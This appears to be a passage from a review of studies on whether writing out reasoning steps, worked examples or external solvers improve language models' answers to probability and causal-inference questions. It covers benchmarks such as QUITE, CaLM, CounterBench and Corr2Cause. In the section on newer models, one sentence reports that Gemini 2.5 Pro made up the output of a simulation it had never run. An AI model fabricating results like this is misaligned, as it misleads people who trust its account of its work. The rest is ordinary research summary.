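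In the experiments of Sprague and colleagues, written steps helped mainly with carrying out a plan. That still holds for short probability problems, but in larger networks the difficulty is forming a plan, and asking the model to write out steps does not give it one.

Adding more written steps of the right kind did not always help either. Listing the probabilities before writing the PAL program raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 19% to 29% and Llama 3's from 40% to 48%, apparently because the models then copied fewer wrong numbers into their code. But the models made more mistakes as their output grew longer. GPT-3.5's accuracy with ProbLog dropped from 62% to 41% when it first had to list both the probabilities and the network's arrows. Llama 3's accuracy on the arrows of ten-variable networks fell from 89% to 56% when it wrote them in the same answer as a simulation.

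Writing code for a solver can introduce new errors. Llama 3 wrote almost flawless Python but sometimes produced ProbLog that would not run, so on two-variable networks it scored 90% with ProbLog and 100% with simulation. BLInD is also well suited to translation, because every text follows the same templates and the three examples cover all the syntax a model needs. On the adapted CLadder questions, GPT-4 scored at least 96% with each of the three methods, compared with 65% for written steps, but those networks are small.

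### Realistic texts

*QUITE* is a harder test of translation. Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2024) built it by dividing 14 published Bayesian networks, on subjects such as medicine, car insurance and severe weather, into 30 smaller ones. The language model Mixtral 8x7B turned most of the probability tables into varied English sentences, which the first author then checked by hand. A variable can have up to three parents and more than two values. Ten networks with 230 questions make up the test, and the average network has six variables and 27 statements.

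One of the smallest networks in the collection is about gallstones, flatulence and the level of an enzyme called amylase. A patient has gallstones with probability 0.1531. Flatulence has probability 0.3925 with gallstones and 0.4307 without, and a very high amylase level has probability 0.0187 with gallstones and 0.0101 without. How likely is a very high level in a patient with flatulence? The solution has to go through gallstones, since they influence both:

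with gallstones: 0.1531 × 0.3925 × 0.0187 ≈ 0.00112

without gallstones: 0.8469 × 0.4307 × 0.0101 ≈ 0.00368

The two add up to 0.00481, and dividing by the overall probability of flatulence, 0.4249, gives about 0.0113.

The scoring is much stricter than in BLInD, because an answer must match the exact value to within one part in ten thousand. Taken literally, this rule would reject the 0.01132 that Schrader and colleagues calculate by hand in their worked solution, because ProbLog returns 0.0113164. A model that rounds intermediate results can therefore fail even when its method is correct, while a solver doesn't have this problem.

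To get written steps, the researchers used CausalCoT, the prompt that has a model identify the graph and the query before it calculates. The table also gives the root-mean-square error, a typical distance between answer and truth that gives extra weight to large misses. For this measure, a missing answer counts as 50%.

| Model and method | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No valid answer (%) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
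| GPT-4 Turbo, zero-shot | 36.7 | 57.6 | 5.7 | 0.304 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CausalCoT | 37.1 | 61.6 | 1.3 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 7.0 | 91.7 | 1.3 | 0.521 |
| Llama 3 8B, CausalCoT | 11.4 | 87.8 | 0.9 | 0.403 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, zero-shot | 9.6 | 77.3 | 13.1 | 0.441 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, CausalCoT | 7.0 | 83.0 | 10.0 | 0.486 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, writing ProbLog | 19.2 | 4.8 | 76.1 | 0.313 |
| Mistral 7B, trained to answer | 21.5 | 78.5 | 0.0 | 0.327 |
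| Mistral 7B, trained to write ProbLog | 54.5 | 16.9 | 28.6 | 0.244 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.9 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.363 |

GPT-4 Turbo's gain of 0.4 points amounts to about one question, but its answers moved slightly further from the truth on average. The prompt's clearest effect was that GPT-4 Turbo answered more often, and most of the additional answers were wrong. Llama 3 8B gained about ten questions and Mixtral lost about six. With either prompt, both had a larger error than a program that always answers 50%.

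This doesn't prove that written steps do nothing for realistic problems. As Schrader and colleagues describe it, the zero-shot prompt contained the statements, the observations and the question, with no mention of an instruction against showing work. GPT-4 Turbo may well have written out calculations unasked, in which case the comparison is between its own steps and those of CausalCoT. BLInD's direct prompt did ask for only a number, and GPT-4's gains there were much larger on networks of two to four variables.

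The comparison with the solver is easier to interpret, at least for Mistral 7B, because the model and the training networks were the same. Schrader and colleagues trained this model on the 20 remaining networks in two ways. It got 21.5% right when trained to state the probability directly. When it was trained to translate the text into ProbLog, the solver got 54.5% right from its programs. Some of this 33-point gain may reflect the strict scoring, but the error, which does not penalize rounding, also fell from 0.327 to 0.244.

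Without such training or any examples, three-quarters of the programs GPT-4 Turbo wrote failed to run. Those that ran gave the right answer about 80% of the time. GPT-4's 98% with ProbLog on BLInD thus depended on fixed templates and good examples. Long texts were the main difficulty even for the trained model. It reached 87.3% when the researchers gave it a correct program for the network and it had to translate only the observations and the question.

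A solver also needs numbers, but a second version of QUITE replaces the percentages with phrases such as "unlikely" (20%) and "almost no chance" (2%), based on a survey of how people understand them. On this version, the trained parser got 1.3% of the answers exactly right, and CausalCoT raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5.7% to 8.7%. The error is more informative here, since it is hardly fair to expect exact answers from such a text. CausalCoT reduced GPT-4 Turbo's error from 0.391 to 0.341, a clearer benefit than with stated percentages. The solver's error was only slightly lower, at 0.319.

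The advantage disappeared in a study where the questions gave no probabilities. Xia, Lu and Eisner (2024), in *Let's Think Var-by-Var*, asked questions such as what an Airbnb with at least two beds costs in Newark. A language model proposed up to four relevant variables and estimated how they were related, then an optimiser found the joint distribution that best fitted these estimates. On three real datasets, this did about as well as having the model think step by step and name a distribution itself, because exact inference cannot make up for inaccurate estimates.

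### From cause to effect and back

Nafar and colleagues break down their results only by network size, so QUITE is the main source on whether the direction of a question matters. Of its 230 test questions, 92 are causal (they go from cause to effect), 62 are evidential, and 26 require explaining away. The other 50 fit none of these types. One example is the question about flatulence and amylase, neither of which causes the other.

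Schrader and colleagues found that causal questions were the easiest. All the models without a solver failed on most evidential and explaining-away questions, with both the zero-shot prompt and CausalCoT. The trained parser with its ProbLog solver handled all three types about equally well. This is expected, since ProbLog applies the same general procedure regardless of the direction of inference.

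The researchers suggest that language models have picked up a good notion of causality in training, perhaps because texts describe effects following from causes more often than the reverse. A simpler explanation is that a Bayesian network's tables already give the probability of each effect given its causes. If a question reports the values of all the parents and of nothing further down the network, the model only has to find the right number in the text. An evidential question always requires at least a sum and a division. The correct answers are unlikely to come from general knowledge, since GPT-4 Turbo got only 3.1% of the questions right without the statements.

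If models lack the concept of reasoning backwards, more practice at calculation should not help them much. If backward questions are harder only because they take more operations, written steps should help once a model can carry out those operations reliably. Results on QUITE cannot show which explanation is right, because it does not compare forward and backward questions of equal length. GPT-4's results on small BLInD networks favour the second explanation. With written steps, it answered 79% of the two-variable questions correctly, which would have been hard without getting a good share of the backward ones right.

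### Working from a table of counts

Both tests state conditional probabilities in the text. Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, instead gave six models a table of how often each combination of values had occurred in a sample. One prompt has 60 observations of three variables and asks for the probability that X is A, given that Z is E. The solver has to pick out the rows where Z is E. Their counts are 5 and 10 for A and 6 and 3 for B, so A accounts for 15 of the 24 cases, or 0.625.

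This study shows how well models that write out their reasoning handle joint and conditional probabilities. It cannot measure the gain from written steps because it has no direct-answer baseline; the prompts either allow an explanation or tell the model to think step by step. The study measures error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute errors in probability over all values. For a variable with two values, this equals the absolute error in either probability.

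Each joint probability takes a single division, and no model's average error exceeded 0.02, even with 54 combinations. Conditional probabilities from the same tables were harder, and the error rose to 0.198 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.177 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.084 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4.1 mini, the best of the six, had an error of 0.016.

Pournemat and colleagues also asked models for the most frequent value instead of its probability, and report that this too was harder for conditional distributions than for joint ones. But their results with 54 combinations are mixed. Llama 3.1 8B was right in 62% of the conditional cases and 21% of the joint ones, and both GPT models also did better on the conditional version. The conditional question can be easier despite the extra work because it leaves only two or three values to choose from, while the joint question leaves 54.

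A single worked example made a large difference. The researchers added a smaller problem with 12 combinations and a solution that selects the rows, adds up the counts and divides. The error on conditional probabilities then fell as follows:

| Model | Without an example | With a worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.198 | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.177 | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.100 | 0.090 |
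| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.084 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.084 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.016 | 0.0003 |

Since the models could write out steps with or without the examples, the improvement came from seeing the method. The one model that hardly benefited is a small reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. These examples helped much more than the worked solutions in BLInD, possibly because the same three-step procedure solves every conditional question in this test, while each BLInD network needs its own sequence of sums.

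Code helped with counting. When the prompt contained the raw observations instead of counts, GPT-4.1 mini found the most frequent of 54 combinations only 28% of the time. With a Python interpreter, it was right 97% of the time, about as often as when the prompt supplied the counts (96%).

The third task was to produce random samples from the distribution. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini matched the joint frequencies more closely than Python's random number generator did, but their samples were not independent. One model wrote in its reasoning that it would list each combination the required number of times and that it had no means of shuffling the list. None of the models did well when they had to work out a conditional distribution first and then sample from it.

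### Newer models

The figures from BLInD and QUITE are for models that OpenAI, Meta and Mistral released in 2023 and 2024. None of those models had the training that now leads many models to reason at length, so the figures do not show that a current model cannot solve a ten-variable network.

The later test most similar to BLInD is by Lu and colleagues. Each of its networks has ten yes-or-no variables, and unlike in BLInD, a variable can have two parents. As in BLInD, answers must be right to within 0.01. Lu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Before any further training, models of all three sizes were more accurate when asked to reason than when asked for the answer alone. On questions about observed variables, the 32-billion-parameter model, prompted to write out steps without being shown examples, was more accurate than a copy trained on 8,000 such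 questions to give the answer directly.

In the wrong solutions, models dropped terms from a sum, treated dependent variables as independent, or copied a wrong number from the problem. Larger models made fewer mistakes in deriving the formula, which is the step where GPT-4 had failed in BLInD's larger networks.

Some current models no longer need a solver for problems that have an exact formula. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of Bayesian updating, Gemma 4 31B computed the exact probabilities of competing hypotheses with its reasoning mode on. With the mode off, it identified the most probable hypothesis but divided the remaining probability incorrectly among the others. On a version without an exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but made up the output of a simulation it had not run. When it had access to code, it ran the simulation and got the right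 answer.

Chain-of-thought reasoning now has little room to improve accuracy on textbook problems. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave eight recent models 50 exercises from an introductory university course, with and without chain-of-thought reasoning. Accuracy averaged 96% over all 16 combinations and exceeded 99% in nine of them, so the differences between the two conditions were modest. They treat chain-of-thought as a function to switch on, and one configuration was ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, so their comparison concerns built-in reasoning at least as much as a request in the prompt.

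The differences were much larger on 20 other exercises, chosen because intuition misleads people on them. Average accuracy was 59%, and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking did best with 84%. Models generally did better with reasoning switched on, but Mistral Large 3 did not. The exercises are often short, but they are hard because the solver has to set up the right conditional probability.

One is a disguised version of the Monty Hall problem. Three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, which the contestant wants. The contestant picks a door. The host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, chooses at random from the unpicked doors that hide a sheep and reveals the ordinary one. Should the contestant switch? The probability of revealing the ordinary sheep was one if the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, one half if it hides the car, and zero if it hides the ordinary sheep. These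 three cases were equally likely at the start, so the contestant has the valuable sheep with probability 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds, and should stay.

The right answer to the classic Monty Hall problem is to switch, and several models gave that answer here as well. Accuracy on a set of well-known puzzles fell by more than 20% on average when Avena and colleagues disguised the wording, and models without chain-of-thought reasoning did worst on the disguised versions.

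## Does writing out steps improve answers about interventions and counterfactuals?

Worked examples improved the strongest 2023 models' answers to causal questions, especially counterfactual ones, but asking the models to write out steps made little difference. Several models of that period could identify which causal links an intervention cuts, but most did no better than guessing on longer counterfactual questions. Models from 2025 often chose the wrong method for studying the effects of real policies. Few of the studies compare written steps with direct answers under controlled conditions, so the evidence on gains is more limited than for conditional probabilities.

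### Nine prompts and 28 models

*Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest comparison of prompts. Its test, CaLM, contains 126,334 questions on 46 causal tasks, in English and Chinese. It adds a level below Pearl's three rungs, called causal discovery, in which the model has to recognise what causes what. CaLM groups the tasks into 21 types of problem. Seven concern interventions, eight concern counterfactuals, and only two, correlation and explaining away, concern association.

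The 28 models date from 2020 to 2023. Thirteen are closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4 and the four original GPT-3 models, which have 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The other 15 are open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered with nine prompts. The basic prompt contained just the question. One chain-of-thought prompt was zero-shot, and another, called manual, included worked solutions written by hand. Others gave one or three ordinary examples, and two pushed the model to change its first answer.

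The zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt did not substantially outperform the basic prompt, and their results were strongly correlated. Worked solutions helped the best models more. GPT-4 exceeded 70% accuracy with them, which no other model did with any prompt, but stayed below 60% with three ordinary examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 59.8% with worked solutions and 52.6% with ordinary examples. These gains are over another few-shot prompt, not the basic one. For weaker models, three ordinary examples were the safer choice, partly because they showed the answer format.

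The best prompt also depended on the type of causal task. Chen, Peng and colleagues recommend one or three ordinary examples for causal discovery and association, three for interventions, and worked solutions for counterfactuals.

Model size may explain why the plain request achieved so little. Wei and colleagues had found gains only in models of about 100 billion parameters, and at least 18 of the 28 models in CaLM are smaller than that. An overall comparison could therefore hide a gain in the few largest models. Model size less easily explains the results on difficult questions. No model averaged more than 30% on questions that required calculation, although GPT-4 exceeded 60% on questions in ordinary language or abstract symbols. As problems became more complex, accuracy fell almost to zero, and in the most complex scenarios no prompt made a marked difference. The researchers also found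 that extra examples helped most on harder tasks, which is compatible with these results if the examples raised very low scores but left them low.

Larger models from the same developer were consistently more accurate, but size did not predict accuracy well across developers. For OpenAI's models, the full comparison mixes size with several years of changes in training. It also relies on a figure of 1.7 trillion parameters for GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. The four original GPT-3 models provide a cleaner comparison because they came out together. This result concerns accuracy, which can rise with size even if the gain from writing out steps does not.

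### Which links does an intervention cut?

CaLM's intervention questions often combine several tasks, such as choosing a formula and calculating with it. Kasetty and colleagues isolated one such task, working out how an intervention changes the graph. Without giving any probabilities, they listed the causal links in sentences such as "a causes b", described an intervention, and asked whether one variable now causes a change in another.

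The test has three graphs. In the bivariate graph, A causes B. In the confounding graph, A causes both B and C. In the mediation graph, A causes B and B causes C, so setting B from outside stops A from affecting C. The researchers also asked each question without the intervention, and counted an answer as right only if the model also answered that version correctly. Otherwise, a model that wrongly answered that there was no link both before and after the intervention would get credit for correctly indicating no change.

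The table gives accuracy in percent when the variables had random letters as names, averaged over interventions on each variable in the graph.

| Model | Bivariate | Confounding | Mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85 | 62 | 54 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 98 | 96 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 96 | 93 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45 | 42 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 65 | 44 |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B identified the links in the original graphs with at least 94% accuracy, so most of their errors came from failing to update the graph. Llama 2 often misidentified the original links.

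A model could also give the right answer because it remembers a fact about the world. To check for this, Kasetty and colleagues replaced the letters with real variables, some of them from a published collection of known causes and effects, such as altitude and temperature. A prompt might state that altitude causes age and age causes temperature, then describe an intervention that sets age. In this graph, altitude no longer affects temperature after the intervention, so the correct answer contradicts what the model has learned about mountains. GPT-4 answered 11 of 15 such questions correctly, against 12 of 15 with random letters. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o answered all 15 correctly in both versions. The researchers conclude that the GPT models do not rely purely on remembered facts.

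That conclusion rests on interventions that cut a known link, but real names lowered accuracy more on other questions. Intervening on A in the confounding graph cuts no links because A has no causes, yet GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on these questions fell from 96% when the variables were letters to 62% when B and C were a pair with a known connection, such as altitude and temperature. The graph leaves out the real link between them, so a model that fills it in from memory will make mistakes. But accuracy was also only 73% when the real variables had no known connection, so memory of specific facts cannot be the whole explanation.

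Kasetty and colleagues did not compare prompts with and without written steps. They asked for a yes or no between two markers, which does not by itself stop a model from reasoning first. Still, their results show little room for improvement in removing arrows, since GPT-4-turbo already made almost no mistakes with random letters. If such a model gets the size of a treatment effect wrong, it is more likely to have chosen the wrong formula or made an arithmetic error than to have mishandled the arrows.

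### What would have happened otherwise

*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) defines seven standard causal quantities. They include the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, two counterfactual quantities that the models tested in CaLM almost always got wrong.

In the earlier example of severely ill patients, 50% recover with treatment and 40% recover without it. The probability of necessity is the chance that a patient who received treatment and recovered would not have recovered without it. The recovery rates determine this probability only if we assume that treatment never prevents a recovery. Under that assumption, 40 of every 50 treated patients who recover would have recovered anyway, so the probability of necessity is 10/50, or 20%.

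González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, give the general formula under this assumption, where x means treated, x′ untreated and y recovered:

PN = [P(y) − P(y | do(x′))] / P(x, y)

In the example, 240 of the 500 severely ill patients recover, so P(y) is 0.48. Of those 240, 200 were treated, so P(x, y), the share of all 500 who were treated and recovered, is 200/500, or 0.40. The result is (0.48 − 0.40) / 0.40 = 0.20, as before. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a patient who went untreated and did not recover would have recovered with treatment. In this example it is (0.50 − 0.48) / 0.12, or about 17%.

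González and Nori also tested whether a counterfactual question is harder when the arithmetic stays almost the same. The direct version asked whether a number is divisible by 6, and stated that any number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6. The counterfactual version asked the same question but told the model to suppose that the number was divisible by 3. Under this supposition, 8 would be divisible by 6 because it is even. They asked each question ten times for every number from 1 to 50. GPT-3.5-Turbo was nearly perfect on the direct version but wrong more than 25% of the time on the counterfactual one. GPT-4 made few errors on either.

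The extra calculation is trivial, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's errors probably arose because the supposition conflicts with a known fact. GPT-4 handled such suppositions well enough to produce probabilities close to the correct ones. For numbers up to 400, divisibility by 3 has a probability of necessity of 1 and a probability of sufficiency of 0.50. The values calculated from GPT-4's answers were 0.984 and 0.505.

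Longer questions were much harder. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 yes-or-no questions about networks of five to nine events. The events have nonsense names, so a model can't answer from remembered facts. In a simplified version, Ziklo causes Blaf, Blaf causes Trune, and Ziklo and Trune together cause Kelp. The model must say whether Kelp would occur if Ziklo had not. Without Ziklo there is no Blaf, so there is no Trune and no Kelp. The rules are deterministic, so the answer follows by logic alone, without the probabilities used in the medical example.

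The questions come in five types. A basic question changes one event, a joint question changes two at once, and a nested question makes a second change that builds on the first. A conditional question adds an observation, and a backdoor question adds a confounder. The correct answer to half of the questions is yes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

With a standard prompt, eight of the ten models scored between 49.6% and 52.8%, including GPT-4o at 52.8% and DeepSeek-V3 at 51.9%. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five types. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest, at 68.0%, but reached only 53.0% on backdoor questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 39.8% overall and 24.0% on conditional questions. A score that far below chance means either that a model is consistently wrong or that many of its replies contain no usable answer. Two doctoral students with expertise in causal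 inference averaged 97.75% on 200 of the questions, which took them four hours.

GPT-4o did worse here than in the test by Kasetty and colleagues, where its results were near-perfect. The counterfactual wording may explain part of the difference, but these questions also involve more than twice as many variables, and a model that answers immediately has to follow the whole chain in a single pass. The theory of serial computation predicts a large gain from written steps on this kind of problem. However, Chen, Singh and colleagues used prompts built specifically for causal inference, including CausalCoT, in their comparison and did not try a plain request for steps.

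### Combining effects along a path

A model can answer individual causal questions correctly and still give answers that are inconsistent with each other. Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* using the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the chance that an outcome would happen with the cause and would not happen without it. For severely ill patients, this probability is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, again assuming that treatment never prevents a recovery. Under that assumption, this counterfactual quantity equals the average effect of the treatment and can be calculated from the results of interventions.

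The quantity has another convenient property. Suppose X affects Y only through C and then D, nothing confounds these relationships, and no cause ever prevents its effect. The value for the whole path is then the product of the values for its links:

PNS(X, Y) = PNS(X, C) × PNS(C, D) × PNS(D, Y)

If the three links have values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the whole path has a value of 0.36. A reliable reasoner should get this result whether it estimates the effect of X on Y directly, goes through C only, goes through D only, or goes through both.

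Maasch and colleagues distinguish validity, which means that estimates are close to the truth, from consistency, which means that they are close to each other. If the true value is 0.36, a model that answers 0.60 by every route is consistent but wrong. If differences of up to 0.05 are acceptable, a model that answers 0.32 by one route and 0.40 by another is valid but inconsistent, because the two answers differ by 0.08.

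The researchers applied this test to seven models from the Llama, Phi and GPT families, with and without chain-of-thought prompting. They asked the models a series of questions about a mathematical word problem and calculated the probabilities themselves from the replies. The answers ranged from neither valid nor consistent to both. Errors grew with the complexity of the causal path for every model except o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

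Error should grow somewhat as small mistakes multiply. If a model's estimate for each of three links is 10% too low, the product is 27% too low. This does not explain why o1 did not show this pattern, unless its errors on the individual links were very small. The contrast suggests that the kind of reasoning a model has learned matters here, but o1 also differs from the other models in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its training.

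### Designing a study of a real policy

All the tests so far supply the causal graph or enough information to reconstruct it, but researchers who study a new tax or health programme have to decide for themselves what to compare. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with 744 published social science studies. The model receives a description of the policy, its aims and the available data, and proposes a design for measuring the policy's effect. A grading model then compares the proposal with the original researchers' design.

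The most important choice is between five standard methods. Difference-in-differences, for example, compares the change over time in a group the policy affected with the change in a group it did not. If incomes rise by 5% in regions with a tax cut and by 3% elsewhere, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points, provided that incomes would otherwise have risen equally. Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a threshold. One study in the collection compares adults on either side of the diagnostic limit for high blood pressure to find out whether a diagnosis changes their diets.

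The researchers score each proposal out of 45 points and convert the total to a scale from 0 to 1. The method, the variable that represents the policy, and the groups to compare are worth 10 points each. The outcome, the control variables and the explanation make up the other 15. The main results come from 74 studies published in 2025, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. GPT-5.1 scored highest of the 12 models, at 0.578. It scored 0.746 on the 670 older studies, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it remembered some of them. The gap between older and newer studies was much larger for the control variables (0.942 against 0.652) than for the choice of method (0.529 against 0.493).

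Another prompt had the model reason step by step, then criticise and revise its own answer. The scores below are for three of the 12 models.

| Model | Overall, standard | Overall, steps and revision | Method, standard | Method, steps and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.578 | 0.612 | 0.493 | 0.507 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.539 | 0.572 | 0.541 | 0.556 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.425 | 0.452 | 0.373 | 0.392 |

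The overall improvement was between 0.027 and 0.034 for all 12 models, and part of it may come from the revision. Scores for choice of method rose by 0.014 to 0.024, or about one or two of the 74 studies. Of those studies, 42 use difference-in-differences, so a program that always picked it would score 0.568 for choice of method. None of the 12 models scored that high, with or without the extra reasoning.

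Reasoning may still be useful for this task, even though the improvement was small. Several of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, can reason before answering without being asked, so the standard prompt is not a clean baseline. That prompt also includes a request for reasons, but only after the model has named its method, too late to influence the choice.

Letting GPT-5.1 answer six times and keeping its most confident answer raised its overall score only to 0.620. A system of several cooperating agents, which also simulates data and runs the proposed analysis on them, reached 0.665 with about the same number of tokens. In this system, GPT-5.1's score for choosing the method rose only to 0.515, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 0.519 to 0.650.

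### Comparing the gains on the three rungs

The largest measured gains are on the first rung of the causal ladder, association. GPT-4 gained 35 to 45 points on small conditional probability problems, compared with direct answers that Nafar and colleagues had restricted to a number. On the second rung, intervention, the clearest comparison found an improvement of about three points out of 100 in designing policy studies. Results on the third rung, counterfactuals, vary widely. With CausalCoT, GPT-4o gained 23 points on the questions by Chen, Singh and colleagues, while GPT-3.5 lost 1.5.

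The tests differ in their models, baselines and types of answer, and CausalCoT does more than ask for steps, so these figures do not show that the gain shrinks from association to intervention and then grows again. Only CaLM used the same set of prompts on every rung, and in its tests worked solutions were the best choice only for counterfactuals. This suggests that writing out steps helps more on the higher rungs, at least for strong models given good examples.

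The amount of calculation a question requires explains the pattern of gains better than its rung on the causal ladder. Many counterfactual questions in CounterBench are long chains of simple deductions, much like the symbolic puzzles on which Sprague and colleagues found large gains. The gain was small for choosing a method for a policy study, which requires judgement about the situation but hardly any calculation.

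Even a test that asked about all three rungs using the same patients would have to account for differences in the amount of arithmetic. Finding the recovery rate among treated patients takes one division using the table of counts. Estimating the recovery rate if everyone were treated takes a separate rate for each group and a weighted average. The probability of necessity requires a similar average for the untreated case, then a subtraction and another division. If the gain from writing out steps increased from rung to rung, the increase could therefore come entirely from the longer arithmetic. To rule this out, the test would also need association questions with just as many steps.

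## Do prompts built on causal inference beat a plain request for steps?

In most direct comparisons, prompts that lay out a causal procedure did better than other kinds of chain-of-thought prompting, by about one point to more than 30. The largest gains came from methods that also added worked examples or split the problem across many calls to the model, and few studies tested these components separately.

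### CLadder and CausalCoT

CausalCoT, the best-known of these prompts, appeared in 2023 with CLadder, the test that Nafar and colleagues later adapted for their probability questions. A program generates CLadder's questions. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes each item as having a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, a query from one of the three rungs, an engine that computes the answer, and a template that puts the graph and query into ordinary language. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the text supplies both the graph and the numbers, so the model never has to judge whether the evidence justifies a causal conclusion. According to Schrader and colleagues, half of the correct answers are yes and half are no.

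CausalCoT has the model extract the causal graph, classify the query, write it in symbols and collect the numbers before calculating. The prompt contains no worked examples, as Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) note in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*.

The treatment example from the first section could be a CLadder question, and its five-step solution goes through the same stages. The main safeguard is the classification step, where the model has to recognise that the question is about an average treatment effect, the difference between treating everyone and treating nobody, and not about the patients doctors actually treated. With a plain request for steps, the model has to notice this distinction without help.

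Schrader and colleagues say CausalCoT's reported gain on CLadder is 10 to 20%, but not whether they mean percentage points or relative change. On their own test, QUITE, it made almost no difference for GPT-4 Turbo. Chen, Singh and colleagues tried it on CLadder's counterfactual questions with two Gemini 1.5 models. Accuracy was 64.8% with CausalCoT and 64.2% with a standard prompt. Neither study compared CausalCoT with a plain request for steps, so their results cannot show what the causal instructions add.

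Chen, Singh and colleagues also examined CausalCoT's mistakes on CounterBench, their test of counterfactual reasoning. In 86% of the wrong answers, the model had identified the causal relationships correctly but drew the wrong inference from them. Most of CausalCoT's guidance covers the preparation for that inference, where these models rarely failed.

A high score on CLadder is also weak evidence of causal reasoning. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found that you can correctly answer nearly all questions about average treatment effects by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". They also trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on features such as question length and the presence of certain words, and it answered 87% of all questions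 correctly.

Clarke and colleagues then deleted the background conditions and the description of the graph, which a formal solution needs. Five recent commercial models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted probabilities instead, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The question generator has been public since 2023, and Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned its patterns from CLadder questions in their training data. Some of the remaining accuracy could also come from general knowledge, because a model can often guess the graph, or even the answer, from familiar variable names. In either case, a prompt can raise a model's yes-or-no score without improving its causal calculations.

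### Inferring causes from correlations

CLadder gives the model the causal graph, but in Corr2Cause, a 2024 test, the model must infer as much of the graph as it can. Each premise covers two to six variables and states which of them correlate and which are independent, either outright or when other variables are held fixed. The model must then judge a hypothesis such as "A directly causes C", which counts as true only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the premise.

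Only about 15% of the hypotheses are true, so a program that always answers no would be about 85% accurate. Researchers therefore mainly report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of true hypotheses that the model finds). The same program would score 0 out of 100 on F1. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) cites, for comparison, F1 scores of 20 for random guessing and 29 for GPT-4.

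The PC algorithm, named after two of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is a standard procedure for solving such problems. Sgouritsa and colleagues turned it into a prompting method, PC-SubQ, in which the model answers eight fixed subquestions in order. In one of their examples, the model must decide whether eating junk food directly affects obesity, given that eating junk food and watching television each correlate with obesity but are independent of each other.

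1. Link every pair of variables. This gives three links.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that the premise describes as independent. The link between junk food and television goes.
3. List the paths that consist of two links. There is one, from junk food through obesity to television.
4. Keep the paths whose ends have no direct link. This path qualifies.
5. Check whether the ends are independent only when the middle variable is held fixed. They are not, since the two habits are independent anyway. Both links therefore become arrows pointing at obesity.
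6. Add these arrows to the graph.
7. Find the direction of any other link that the existing arrows determine. No undirected links are left.
8. Compare the hypothesis with the graph. An arrow runs from junk food to obesity, so the hypothesis is true.

Obesity is a collider here, a variable that two arrows point to. The fifth step works because the habits would correlate if obesity instead caused both, or if one habit affected the other through obesity. If they did correlate but became independent once obesity was held fixed, obesity could be their common cause or the middle of a chain in either direction. The hypothesis would hold in only one of those three graphs, so the correct answer would be no.

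The algorithm assumes no hidden common causes and no effects that cancel out exactly. The first assumption would be doubtful for real data on diet and weight, since stress might lead to both snacking and weight gain.

### How well PC-SubQ works

PC-SubQ makes two calls to the model for each subquestion, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, so it needs 16 calls per problem. The prompts for later subquestions include earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them. Each subquestion comes with worked examples of that step alone, 28 in total.

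Sgouritsa and colleagues compared PC-SubQ with five other prompts. Two were direct prompts, one with no examples and one with six. The other three were a plain request for steps, a request for steps that named the PC algorithm, and six worked solutions that followed the algorithm. PC-SubQ had the highest F1 score on all five models tested: Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Ultra 1.0, PaLM 2 L, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

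The gains differed a lot between models. PaLM 2's score rose from 30 with worked solutions to 64 with PC-SubQ. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar put the improvement over the best other prompt at less than 10% for nearly all the models, and say most models still scored below 50. PaLM 2's accuracy with PC-SubQ was 88.7%, only about four points higher than if it had always answered no.

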